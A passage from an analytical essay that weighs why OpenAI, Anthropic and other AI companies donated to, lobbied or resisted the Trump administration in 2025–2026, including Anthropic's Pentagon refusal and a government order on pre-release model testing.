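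The listing is good evidence that a frontier company could survive a serious conflict with the administration, but weaker evidence that resistance was good for business. Demand for Claude explains much of the growth, and Anthropic might have been worth more with its Pentagon work intact. The sale also came after Lutnick said the company was "back on the right side". Barmann noted the massive expenses shown in Anthropic's filing for the sale, and with those expenses the company could not easily have delayed it. Nobody knows how investors would have reacted if the June shutdown had still been in force.

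### Whether lobbying or the models changed the government's mind

The timing suggests that lobbying did not cause the administration's new interest in safety tests in 2026. If it had, this would be the most important example of corporate influence in the period. Anthropic had asked for more government testing in March 2025, and Sacks accused it of fear-mongering that October. Officials began drafting the testing order only after Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026. The British institute's results for GPT-5.5 also showed that Anthropic had not invented the danger.

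Lobbying affected the timing and content of the administration's response. Calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks delayed the order but did not stop it, and Trump signed a version of it less than two weeks later. He seems to have taken up the subject because of the models' hacking ability.

Public opinion probably helped. In May, more than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged him to require testing and approval of powerful models. Kahn reported that in a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The institute campaigns on AI risk and so has an interest in that result, but whatever the exact figure, Trump had midterm elections to consider.

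Anthropic had some influence on how officials saw the problem. When it limited access to Mythos and explained why, it gave them a vivid example of the risk it had been describing for years. But its lobbying probably didn't persuade them, since Anthropic was the first company whose models they took off the market.

### Why the evidence cannot settle the question

There are only six companies, and they differ in several ways at once. The three Pentagon suppliers that gave to Trump's causes, directly or through their leaders or owners, also reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic did neither. This group has no donor that refused the terms and no non-donor that accepted them, so comparing the companies cannot separate the effect of donating from the effect of accepting the terms.

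The answer also depends on when the results are judged. In May 2025 the donations seemed to have bought little. Trump had imposed tariffs that hurt Apple and was continuing an antitrust case against Meta. Axios' *Big Tech's inauguration hangover* (2025) suggested that the biggest winner among the companies at the inauguration was TikTok, whose parent had given very little. By the end of the year Trump had loosened restrictions on chip exports and signed the order on state laws, and the New York Times article reprinted in The Star concluded that the largest technology companies were getting almost everything they wanted. The inaugural gifts had not changed in between. The later decisions could still have been made in exchange for them, but the longer the delay, the more other causes there are to consider.

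Much of the contact was also private. The May phone calls became public because people told reporters. A threat that worked, or a request that a company quietly declined, might never become public. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent open conflicts relative to quiet agreements, which could make companies look more independent than they were.

### OpenAI and Anthropic under the four explanations

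OpenAI and Anthropic are the best pair for comparing motives because they sell similar products to similar customers, and neither was defending a federal antitrust suit when Trump took office.

| Explanation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Favour-seeking | Fairly strong: its leaders made unusually large gifts while it lobbied against state laws | Weak before June 2026; stronger once it was preparing to sell shares |
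| Fear of punishment | Weak in 2025; strong after officials took Fable 5 offline | Cannot explain the February refusal; fits the friendlier tone after June |
| Sincere agreement | Mixed: Altman's praise of Trump was new, but some of his objections to regulation were not | Strong on military limits and regulation, which it defended at a cost |
| Commercial motives | Strong for data centres and cheap chatbots | Strong for cheap chatbots and data centres; possible for its resistance |

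Days after the inauguration, Altman wrote in a post quoted by Public Citizen that watching Trump more carefully had "really changed my perspective on him". The change may have been sincere, but it coincided with OpenAI's need for electricity, chips and federal customers. Favour-seeking and commercial motives together explain most of OpenAI's conduct in 2025. Fear became an important motive in June 2026, when OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 about two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a company that refused.

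Anthropic's refusal in February is harder to explain commercially, though analysts interviewed by Salon suggested some possible motives. Ari Abelson, who co-founded a company that detects AI-generated content, thought Anthropic's position would appeal to its educated, mostly Democratic-leaning users. David Krueger, who runs a group campaigning for a moratorium on AI, suggested that it helped to attract researchers. Schiff said Anthropic might be betting on a friendlier Democratic administration in 2029, but also traced the decision to the company's founding concern with safety. Anthropic did benefit commercially, but Amodei could not count on that when he refused. The company most likely took that risk out of belief, then worked so hard to repair the relationship out of commercial interest.
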